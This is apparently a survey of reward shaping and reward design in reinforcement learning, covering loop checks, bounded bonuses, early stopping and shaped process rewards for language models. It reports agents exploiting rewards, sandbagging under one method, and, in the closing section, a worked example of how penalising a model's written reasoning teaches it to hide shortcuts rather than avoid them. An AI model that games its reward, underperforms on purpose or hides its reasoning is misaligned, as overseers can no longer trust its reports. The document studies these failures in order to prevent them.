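| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

An agent acting at random almost never reached the remote spot, so Mirage looked like the best of the imperfect rewards. The mixed sample revealed the flaw because expert actions often took the agent around the wall, and random actions then took it off the path to the goal. In practice, a designer doesn't know where a reward has such a flaw, and a trained agent may go to exactly the places the sample barely covers.

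*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that a sample can cover only a small fraction of the pairs of states in an environment. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 such pairs, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC averages over all the pairs, and recorded data contain no reward for most of them. This matters less for a shaping term written as a formula, because the designer can evaluate it for any pair. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating STARC's value function in a large environment can take as much computation as training a policy, and these methods were meant to avoid that training.

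### Looking for profitable cycles

Several of the failures in earlier sections involve an agent that repeats a short loop for its bonus. A designer can look for such loops without a reference reward or a trained agent:

1. List the situations that affect the bonus and the moves between them. Staying put counts as a loop of one step.
2. For each loop, add up the shaped reward over one round, with discounting. Call the total g and the number of steps n.
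3. Divide g by 1 − γⁿ, which gives the return from repeating the loop forever.
4. Compare this with the shaped return from finishing the task from the same starting point.

In Klassen's row of positions with the one-way bonus of 3, a step right that stops short of the goal earns 2 and a step left earns −1. One round of stepping right and back is worth 2 − γ. The discount factor decides whether repeating it is worthwhile:

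| Discount factor | Repeat the loop forever | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 103.0 |
| 0.999 | 500.8 | 105.7 |

The same bonus is harmless at a discount factor of 0.99 and harmful at 0.999, so the designer should repeat the check after changing the discount factor. If there are too many loops to list, a shortest-path algorithm such as Bellman–Ford can check whether any loop has a positive total without discounting. A positive total is only a warning, because the designer still has to compare the loop with finishing the task.

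Running the calculation on the shaping term alone also tests whether code for a potential-based term is correct. Repeating any loop from state s forever should give the same total, −Φ(s). The bonus for moving from A to B fails this test because an agent in A gets 0 by staying there and 5.26 by shuttling between A and B.

The check misses harm that happens only once, such as a detour for a milestone bonus or a jump into a pit to escape further penalties. The designer should therefore also compare the returns from all the ways a run can end. The check can also miss loops that nobody thought to include. *ELLA* (2021), which rewards agents for completing simple instructions on the way to a larger task, guards against unforeseen loops by capping the bonus an agent can earn from each instruction in a run.

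### How trial and error goes wrong

Most designers rely on trial runs. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. It then studied how this affects the reward, using a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

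Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each reward under each setting of the learner. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training and compared the rankings between settings. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.04 to 0.12 when they changed the discount factor and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. A smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

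Chance may account for part of this disagreement, since ten agents are few and many of the rewards may have been about equally good. But the largest differences persisted over 1,000 further training runs. Agents trained on one reward spent between about 5,000 and 20,000 steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8. A designer who tested this reward at only one of these settings would have misjudged it at the other.

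The researchers also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. The sparse task reward would have been enough for any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added shaping. They tried about four rewards each. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards made the correct policy optimal. Only 47% also did so when the corners were opposite. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. It worked in the easier layouts, but when the water was far from the food, the best policy left the agent hungry. A trial run in an easy layout would not have revealed the mistake.

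Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning that a designer had tuned the reward to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. They counted a final reward as overfit if one of the same person's earlier attempts did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants they could assess. One of them had tried a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger with a version of DQN, but submitted one that gave 1,031. The criterion is easy to meet, and participants had little reason to make their reward work with other algorithms, because they could win a bonus only for how well it worked with the one they chose.

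The study also recorded participants reasoning aloud. Most (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which collects 0.3 at almost every step, even though the ranking of the states seems sensible. With a discount factor of 0.99, that policy has a discounted return of nearly 30, which the participant could have calculated before training an agent.

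## Limiting what a shaping term can earn

Calculating what a loop earns also shows how large a bonus can safely be. In the two-state world, with its discount factor of 0.9, suppose the designer adds a bonus of w for each move from A to B. An agent that starts in A and shuttles forever collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of

w + 0.81w + 0.81²w + … = w/0.19

An agent that moves to B once and stays there earns w + 9. Shuttling earns more once w exceeds about 2.11. Below that threshold, the bonus doesn't change the best policy. The cruder 2e bound, which uses only the most and the least that any policy can earn from the bonus, guarantees this only for w up to about 1.71.

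The threshold depends heavily on whether the agent can keep earning the task reward. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, the threshold falls only slightly, to 2.01, because staying in B becomes more valuable along with the loop. If B instead has an exit that gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, the threshold is again 2.11 at a discount factor of 0.9, but it drops to 0.20 at 0.99. At the higher discount factor, rewards from later trips around the loop count for more, while the agent still collects the exit reward only once.

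Long waits between prizes have a similar effect. In the gateway example from Marklund and colleagues, the gateway reward needed to trap the agent falls from about 0.99 to 0.1 when the average wait rises from 100 steps to 1,000.

### Bonuses too small to replace success

Instead of fading a bonus out, a designer can limit its size and keep it throughout training. *ELLA* does this for agents that follow written instructions in BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds. An agent told to put a red ball next to a blue box receives the task reward only if it succeeds, but it also gets a bonus of λ for completing simpler instructions on the way, such as going to the red ball. One classifier detects whether the agent has completed a simple instruction, and another predicts whether that instruction is relevant to the task.

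Each simple instruction can earn the bonus only once per run. If the run succeeds, all its bonuses are subtracted from the reward at the last step, as in potential-based intrinsic motivation, so the run has the same return as it would without them. Failed runs keep their bonuses, since otherwise they would all have a return of zero and the agent would learn nothing from partial progress.

The remaining danger is that an agent might prefer to fail and keep its bonuses. In the worst case, the best policy succeeds only at the time limit of H steps and receives a reward of r, while a failed run completes all n simple instructions. The second run cannot have the higher return if

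λ < γᴴ × r / n

One of the tasks has a time limit of 128 steps, 36 simple instructions and a discount factor of 0.99. Succeeding at the last moment gives a reward of 2, so λ must be below about 0.015. A bonus this small may do little to speed up learning, but a designer who knows more about the task can use a larger one. If the best policy always finished within 40 steps, where the reward is about 14.4, and no run could complete more than 10 simple instructions, the limit on λ would be about 0.96.

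The bound also covers an agent partway through a run. If it finishes the task, it loses the bonuses it has already received and the chance to collect more, but together these can never exceed nλ. The bound holds even if the classifiers are inaccurate. A measurement fault like the one that rewarded flipping the Lego brick could earn at most one bonus per instruction. Learning is more sensitive to classifier errors. When the researchers cut the data for the first classifier to 100 examples, its accuracy fell to 66% and the agents failed to learn properly.

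The designer has to know the time limit, the size of the final reward and how many bonuses a run can collect. The task reward must be zero except on success, so adding an exploration bonus invalidates the calculation. The proof also assumes that the agent can be sure of succeeding. When success depends partly on luck, an agent may accept a slightly lower chance of it in return for larger bonuses in the runs that fail.

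Across six tasks, with three training runs per method, agents with these bonuses mostly learned faster than agents without them. The bonuses did not help on a task where the simple instructions were about as hard as the task itself, and they helped only slightly on a task with more than a million possible instructions. The tests measured learning speed, not exploitation of the bonuses.

### A floor under the task return

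Another option is to leave the bonus as it is and constrain the policy. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, train two policies side by side. One learns only from the added reward. The other learns from both rewards, but its task return must be at least as high as the first policy's. It maximises

(1 + α)J + H

where J is the task return and H is the return from the added reward. The weight α rises while the second policy is behind on the task and falls while it is ahead, so the designer does not have to tune the balance by hand.

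In 29 simulated robot tasks, this method had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the added reward alone. The researchers then asked 12 graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's carefully tuned reward, the method scored 0.94 across the 12 rewards, compared with 0.44 for training on the students' rewards alone.

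Potential-based shaping scored 0 in the same test. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that policy invariance is of little practical use, but they used the added reward itself as the potential. That reward can depend on the agent's actions, and the invariance theorem does not apply when it does.

The floor is only as high as the first policy's task return. In the two-state world with a bonus of 3, a policy trained on the bonus alone shuttles and has a task return of 0. Every policy meets that floor, so the constraint permits shuttling, which has a higher combined return (15.8) than moving to B and staying there (12). An earlier method sets the floor at the task return of a policy trained on the task reward alone. That floor would be 9 here and would rule out shuttling. But in complex robot tasks, such a policy often does much worse than one trained on the added reward, and Lee and colleagues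 got worse results with that floor. Their own method isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy.

A designer who has a trusted policy can also penalize the agent for straying from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* explains that a strong penalty keeps the agent's performance close to the trusted policy's, which is a problem if that policy is poor. A weak penalty lets the agent exploit the reward.

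### Penalizing known exploits

Osei designed a constraint for the cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs. Osei first compared two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts to confirm that the sensor reward allowed this exploit. One policy covered all the dirt, and the other carried it to the bin. Their final sensor counts were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9, but the first policy made no deliveries and the second averaged 3.6.

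The constrained agent gets one penalty point each time it covers dirt, and another if it is still carrying dirt when the run ends. Training subtracts 2 from the reward for each point. Covering a cell raises the sensor count by 1 but adds a penalty of 2, so it now reduces the reward. The potential-based term is unchanged, so any change in which behaviour is best must come from the penalty.

| Agent | Rise in sensor count | Deliveries | Cost |
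|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| With the penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In each row, the rise in the sensor count equals the deliveries plus the cost. Osei proves this always holds in this environment, because any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still on the robot. If training could cap the cost at K, deliveries would be at least the rise in the sensor count minus K. Osei did not test such a cap. The constrained agent covered no dirt, so its cost of 1 means it finished the run still carrying dirt, although the paper describes it as having abandoned none.

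To write this constraint, the designer must know and be able to detect every way to raise the sensor count without a delivery. But a designer who could do that could also subtract those false counts from the sensor count to get the number of deliveries, which is the intended objective. The constraint works here because it supplies the information the sensor lacked. It would not protect against an exploit the designer had not listed.

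The experiment also does not show that the penalty was enough by itself. The constrained agent trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the constrained agent's deliveries fell back towards the unconstrained agent's. The penalty removed the reason to cover dirt, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn what to do instead.

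### Stopping before the exploit pays

An imperfect reward may still be useful early in training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies when to stop training on such a reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

Each policy can be treated as a point given by its visit counts, and each reward as a direction, as in the theory of hackable rewards. The angle between two rewards' directions is 0° if the rewards rank all policies identically and 180° if they rank them in opposite orders. This angle belongs to the STARC family of reward distances, so adding potential-based terms to a reward does not change it.

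The two-state world with a bonus of 2.5 shows how the task return can rise and then fall during training. Suppose training begins with a policy that chooses at random between staying and moving, which has a task return of 2.25. At first the agent learns to spend less time waiting in A, which raises both the task return and the shaped return. Once it never waits in A, it can change only how often it leaves B. Leaving more often raises the shaped return but lowers the task return. If training always takes the steepest route through the space of visit counts, the task return rises to 2.80 and then falls to 0.

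To use the stopping rule, the designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the training reward and the true one. Training stops when the next step satisfies

gain in training return / distance moved < ‖R‖ × sin θ

The length of a step is the distance between the visit counts before and after it. ‖R‖ is the size of the training reward after removing everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies. A step at an angle φ to the training reward's direction gains ‖R‖ × cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further from the step, so the step is safe only if φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently, if cos φ is at least sin θ.

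The table applies the rule to two sizes of bonus, assuming the designer knows the exact angle between the task reward and the shaped reward.

| Bonus | Angle | Task return at the start | When the rule stops training | If training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53° | 2.25 | 3.96 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 78° | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0 |

Stopping prevents the collapse with the larger bonus. With the smaller bonus, which is harmless, stopping gives up more than half of the return the agent could have reached. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases because it guards against a fall in any reward within the angle, and some of those rewards would fall if training continued.

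Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in 2023 on grids, trees and random problems small enough to solve by standard calculation. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of problem and reward. The rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule may give no protection. In large problems, the designer also has to estimate the visit counts, which can take a lot of computation and be imprecise.

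No later work seems to have tested this rule directly on agents that learn with neural networks. Some recent results suggest limits to early stopping in general. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning raised its training reward from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed close to zero, so stopping early would have preserved no real gain. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that early stopping limits real gains as well as those from exploiting the reward, since it does not distinguish between them. A theoretical result is more hopeful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under certain conditions, that even a very incomplete reward can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

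### Working backwards from the best policy

If the designer already knows the best policy, a search can find bonuses that keep it best. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, EXPRD. It gives rewards in only a few states, so that people can read and check them. In every state, each wrong action must be worse than the right one by a minimum margin taken from the task reward. Among the rewards that meet this condition, EXPRD looks for one that makes the right actions stand out over horizons from 1 to 32 steps.

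Any policy that is optimal under the new reward is then also optimal under the task reward, although some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal. This condition is stricter than the threshold of 2.11 in the two-state world. Under the task reward, staying in B is better than leaving by 1.9. A bonus of w for moving from A to B shrinks that margin to 1.9 − 0.9w, so EXPRD would rule out any positive bonus on its own. It would allow the bonus if leaving B also carried a penalty of 0.9w, which resembles the repayment in potential-based shaping.

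Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD in a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. For comparison, they chose five important states by hand, favouring the doorways, and gave a reward of 1 for the right action there and −1 for any other. Agents trained on this reward settled on a worse policy, even though every bonus was for a correct action. A likely reason is that they collected the same bonus repeatedly. When EXPRD set the reward values for the same five states, the agents learned the task. They did about as well when EXPRD also selected the states and used only three.

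The search needs the transition probabilities and the optimal policies, so it cannot help a designer who is training an agent to discover what to do. Devidze and colleagues suggest other uses, such as educational software, where the learner is a person and the teacher already knows the solution. For larger problems, they group similar states and solve the simplified version first.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

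Reward-robust training prepares the agent for a set of alternative rewards, since the specified reward may be wrong. An adversary in the training algorithm searches this set for the reward that gives the current policy the lowest return. The algorithm then updates the policy to raise that worst-case return.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that many rewards in the set differ only by a potential-based term. When estimates are noisy, the adversary can waste effort moving among these rewards without finding anything worse for the agent. The researchers therefore remove the potential-based part first. Removing it exactly doesn't change the solution to the worst-case problem, but in eight benchmark tasks, agents trained this way had higher average returns than agents trained with the usual robust methods.

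In one test, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with random changes to the reward that could reward walking backwards. They then measured its return under the original reward. When the changes were large, the average return was −188 with their potential-based part removed and −260 with it left in. Adding that part back in stages lowered the return at each stage. However, the test measured only returns, and a low return can come from poor learning as well as from exploitation.

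### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in the knowledge they demand.

| Method | What the designer must know | When the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small bonuses, *ELLA* | Time limit, final reward and number of possible bonuses | The task reward is wrong or is not limited to success |
| Floor under the task return, Lee and colleagues | How to measure the task reward | The added reward alone produces a poor policy |
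| Penalties for exploits, Osei | Every exploit and how to detect it | The agent finds an exploit that is not on the list |
| Early stopping, Karwowski and colleagues | The largest possible angle to the true reward, and the visit counts | The real angle is larger |
| EXPRD, Devidze and colleagues | Transition probabilities and optimal policies | The task reward is wrong |
| Reward-robust training, Liu and colleagues | How far the true reward may differ from the training reward | The true reward lies outside the chosen set |

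A designer can often obtain the figures for the small-bonus method before training. These figures contain no information about the intended objective, so the method is easy to use but cannot correct a mistake in the task reward. Penalties, early stopping and robust training can limit the damage from such a mistake if the designer knows something about how the task reward differs from the intended objective. For early stopping, an expert who can judge the true reward of sample behaviour may be able to estimate the angle.

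## Shaped rewards in the training of language models and by them

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on grids, games and simulated robots. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, often rewarding individual reasoning steps as well as the answer. Language models have begun to write and score rewards for other agents.

### A response as a run

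Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, explain how text generation fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so the transition involves no chance. A run ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is typically zero until then, and the discount factor is almost always 1.

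The reward at the end of a response is called the outcome reward. For a maths problem, it might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response can run to thousands of tokens, and the outcome reward doesn't indicate which of them helped. Developers therefore divide the response into steps, such as paragraphs or lines of a proof, and add a process reward for each step. These rewards may come from people, from a second model trained on people's judgements, or from a program.

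Process rewards are shaping terms if the designer only wants correct answers. If the designer also wants sound reasoning, they are partly a task reward, and there is no reason to make them cancel out.

A grid agent can return to a cell, but a text only gets longer, so each state can arise in only one way. If each step's score depends only on the text so far, the designer can define a state's potential as the total of all scores up to that point, which makes every score a difference in potential. Some process rewards are still unsafe, because the classical guarantee also requires potentials to be equal wherever a run can end. Every complete response to a prompt must therefore receive the same total process reward. A bonus for each step violates this requirement, since a model can increase its total reward by restating the same idea.

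### Paying for steps or for progress

Suppose the score for a step is the estimated chance, after that step, that the model will reach the right answer. The chance starts at 0.3. A direct response raises it to 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in three steps. A padded response restates the problem for 20 steps, which leaves the chance at 0.3, and then gives a wrong answer. The table shows the total reward under four rules.

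| Reward | Direct and correct | Padded and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome plus sum of scores | 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Outcome plus lowest score | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Outcome plus changes in score | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 |

Summing the scores treats a potential as if it were a reward, so a response padded with extra steps gets a higher total. Cheng and co-authors, cited by Yang and colleagues, identified this summing as a primary cause of exploitation with process rewards. They reduced the problem by valuing each step at the lowest score still to come, which extra steps can never raise.

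When each step is rewarded by the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the initial score of 0.3. The final score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the changes add up to the outcome minus 0.3. Like doubling the outcome reward, this doesn't change the ranking, and the number of steps no longer matters.

### A discount that depends on length

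Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, train models on maths problems with a reward of this kind, modified to favour short responses. They cut each response into 8 or 16 segments at points where the model was unsure of the next token. At each cut, they make the model answer at once, in at most 16 tokens, and repeat this eight times. The share of correct answers is the potential. The tokens in a segment then receive credit based on

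R + 0.3 × [γₖΦ(next) − Φ(now)]

Here R is the outcome reward, and Φ(now) and Φ(next) are the potentials at the start and end of the segment. The discount γₖ is close to 1 for a short segment and falls in a straight line as the segment gets longer, down to a floor of 0.9. The bracket can be split into two parts:

[Φ(next) − Φ(now)] − (1 − γₖ)Φ(next)

The first part rewards progress, and the second is a penalty that grows with the segment's length and with the potential, so wordiness is penalized most when the model is already close to the answer.

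This reward lacks the classical guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem requires the shaping term to use the return's discount, which is effectively 1 here. The progress terms cancel along the response, but the penalties add up to a total that depends on how the model writes. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a variable discount changes the optimal policy, and they intend this change because the outcome reward ignores length.

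They instead prove the weaker property that every correct response has a higher total reward than every incorrect one if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. The weight here is 0.3. Potentials lie between 0 and 1, so an incorrect response can gain at most 0.3 from progress, and the penalties only lower that. A correct response receives at least 1 and loses at most 0.3, so its total is at least 0.7.

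However, the proof doesn't cover the choice between ways of reasoning that succeed more or less often, which is the only choice the model has, since it can't simply choose to be correct. Suppose it writes eight long segments with an average potential of 0.5. The charges total 0.3 × 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.12. If the outcome counts once per response, a correct answer is worth 1.3, including the final potential. Avoiding the charges could then raise the model's shaped return even if it lowered accuracy by as much as 9 percentage points.

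The method also departs from the theorem in how it assigns credit. In a full return, the potential an agent gains on reaching a state is subtracted when it moves on. Ai and colleagues credit each segment only with its own shaping term, so the subtraction falls on the next segment and the earlier one keeps its gain. Errors in the potential therefore don't cancel. For example, a segment that sets up a long but reliable calculation may receive little reward, because the model can't yet give the answer in 16 tokens.

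In practice, the models' responses became shorter and more accurate. The table gives average accuracy and response length on five sets of maths problems. The baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's outcome reward with the group's average. Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) is an earlier method that adds a bonus to each segment of a response, based on the outcome minus the potential at the segment's start.

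| Model | GRPO, outcome only | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

Ai and colleagues sampled about 1,000 answers per problem set, but they report no variation between training runs.

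When Ai and colleagues lowered the floor on the discount from 0.9 to 0.7, responses to one set of competition problems became another 26% shorter and performance collapsed. With a discount of 0.7, a segment that raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 earns 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625 = −0.0125, so the model is penalized for real progress. The researchers calculate that this can happen whenever the floor is at or below 0.875, and they call the collapse at 0.7 mathematically inevitable. But a floor of 0.8 is also below that limit, and it reduced accuracy on the same problems by less than one percentage point.

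They also warn that MRT invites "sandbagging", in which a model lowers its own chance of success to earn more for recovering. For a correct response, with an outcome of 1, the gaps between outcome and potential add up to 0.8 if the potentials at the start of three segments are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, but to 2.3 if they are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. During training, the share of segments that lowered the potential spiked late under MRT and declined steadily under SHAPE. This fits the warning but doesn't establish it. If each segment receives only its own bonus, the model gains nothing by lowering the potential in earlier segments, because the potential at the start of a segment is already fixed when the model writes that segment.

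### Step rewards from a proof checker

A program can check formal proofs step by step, without estimating a prover's chance of success. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean checks whether the whole proof is valid and, if it isn't, locates the errors.

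Kim and Yun turn these reports into scores:

- In a valid proof, every tactic scores 1.
- In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
- The first tactic with an error, and every tactic after it, scores −0.1.

They subtract the model's success rate over four attempts at the theorem and give the result to the first token of the tactic, which usually names the command. The outcome reward still applies to all tokens.

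They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems. The table shows how many test theorems one of them, STP-Lean, could prove in 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Further training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
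| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic scores to the outcome reward improved results by 0 to 1.4 percentage points across both models, with either 32 or 64 attempts.

These scores fail the test of equal totals for a shaping term. Before the subtraction, a valid proof with three tactics collects 3 and one with ten collects 10, so padding a proof raises its total. Kim and Yun found no sign of padding, as the average proof length stayed about the same during training. One possible reason is that each tactic received only its own score. When they instead credited each tactic with the sum of later scores, training was less stable and the success rate on MiniF2F was 57.5% instead of 59.2%.

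Kim and Yun relate their scores to potentials but claim no guarantee. In their ideal version, the potential is the chance that the proof so far can be completed. It rises as the model adds valid tactics and drops to zero at the first error. They call this a "normative model" and treat their scores as a coarse approximation to changes in the potential.

They also show that the scores along any single proof can be written exactly as differences in potential. One sets the potential at the end to zero and works backwards. This works for any list of numbers, so it doesn't restrict the scores. It also gives the same state different potentials in different attempts. The starting state would have a potential of −3 in a valid three-tactic proof and 0.1 in a proof that fails at its only tactic. The theorem requires one potential per state, and no such potential can fit these scores, because the score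 for an opening tactic depends on whether the rest of the proof succeeds.

The proof checker can also accept a step that is valid but not useful. One problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad requires finding all functions that satisfy an equation. In one failed attempt, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, then called an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic that can't handle an unknown function. Only that last call received the penalty for an error. The substitutions were valid Lean but did not bring the model closer to a proof, which a potential based on the chance of success could have shown.

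### Rewards written by a language model

Language models can also design the rewards for other agents. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions as short programs from task descriptions, and PPO trained agents on them. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. One reward function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, with a success rate of about 5%. The loop check described earlier would have raised a warning, because with a discount factor of 0.99, collecting this bonus forever is worth up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

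The researchers found two recurring kinds of failure. Some reward functions gave so many small rewards that together they outweighed the reward for success. Others contained errors in how they used the environment's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Rewards too weak to help were rarer.

To repair such functions, the researchers trained an agent briefly and returned the results to the language model with a diagnosis. One rule flagged possible exploitation when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The model could revise its function up to three times. The table gives final success rates, averaged over ten training runs.

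| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava barrier | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Much of the improvement may have come from telling the model about common mistakes, which were not in the first prompt. When the revision prompt contained only numerical results, the success rate in the corridor task was 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular function, raised it to 70.7%. The researchers then gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface from the start. Revision still raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

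The diagnosis could also do harm. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the rule for detecting exploitation raised success in the corridor task from 71% to 100%. Simulated runners have no defined success, so their recorded success rate was always zero while the reward was high. The rule therefore raised an alarm every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

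### Model judgements as potentials

None of those generated rewards guaranteed policy invariance. A designer can instead use a model's judgements as a potential, so that mistakes in them do not change which policy is optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests this on simulated robot arms. A vision-language model judges which of two images of the scene is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these comparisons, which is used as the potential. The method recomputes stored rewards whenever the potential changes.

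The judgements were poor. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, while always choosing the same picture would have been right 49.5% of the time. The less accurate model was used in four of the tasks, and in each it chose the second picture in at least 80% of pairs.

The researchers compared this method with one that added the learned score directly to the sparse task reward, using five training runs for each. Adding the score directly improved learning in two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, but interfered with it in three others. Agents with potential-based shaping learned faster than agents without shaping in all five tasks. In two further tasks, where the judgements were no better than chance, potential-based shaping did slightly better than no shaping, while adding the score directly did worse.

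They also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate. In 20 runs where every label was wrong, agents at first learned more slowly than unshaped agents, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. The researchers suspect that even a misleading potential can make an agent explore more.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* applies the same idea to a language model that also plans. The model divides a task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one. The paper argues that using the score as a potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are. Its shaping term for a step from s to s′ under subgoal g is

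γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

This cancels as long as the subgoal stays the same. Suppose the first subgoal is to pick up a key, and the agent completes it, for a score of 1. The next subgoal is to open a door, and its score in the same state is 0.2. The agent receives γ × 1 for the first subgoal, but the next step subtracts only 0.2. The difference of 0.8 is never subtracted, so completing a subgoal earns the agent something much like a milestone bonus. An agent could gain reward from a plan with many easy subgoals. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′), would restore the cancellation.

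The paper's numerical check could not reveal this problem because it used a three-state world with no change of subgoal. The best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the task reward. The check also left a nonzero potential at the final state, which adds a remainder to the return. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return fell from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas it would have fallen to −0.1 if the final potential had been zero. The remainder did no harm here because the world has only one way to end.

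No agent in the paper learned from the language model's scores. The researchers ran one training experiment, with three runs per method, but switched shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks. The agent with a planner had a success rate of 9.3%, compared with 28.1% for PPO alone. The agent with a planner never advanced past its first subgoal, because the program that checked whether a subgoal was complete looked for phrases such as "pick up" and the plans used different wording.

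### A penalty on what a model writes

Some reward terms are added to deter a behaviour rather than to guide learning. A developer might subtract reward whenever a model's written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. Such a penalty can change what the model writes more than what it does. Yang and colleagues cite Baker and co-authors, who found that light pressure on a model's reasoning may improve performance, but heavy penalties taught models to hide their intentions.

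A simple example shows why such a penalty can have that effect. Suppose a shortcut raises the outcome reward by 0.5 and discussing it brings a penalty of 1. A model that takes no shortcut gains 0, one that discusses its shortcut loses 0.5, and one that takes it silently gains 0.5. The model therefore has an incentive to hide the shortcut but not to avoid it. A model can escape a penalty on its written reasoning by changing what it writes without changing what it does, whereas Osei's robot could escape the penalty for covering dirt only by not covering dirt, because that penalty applied to the act itself.

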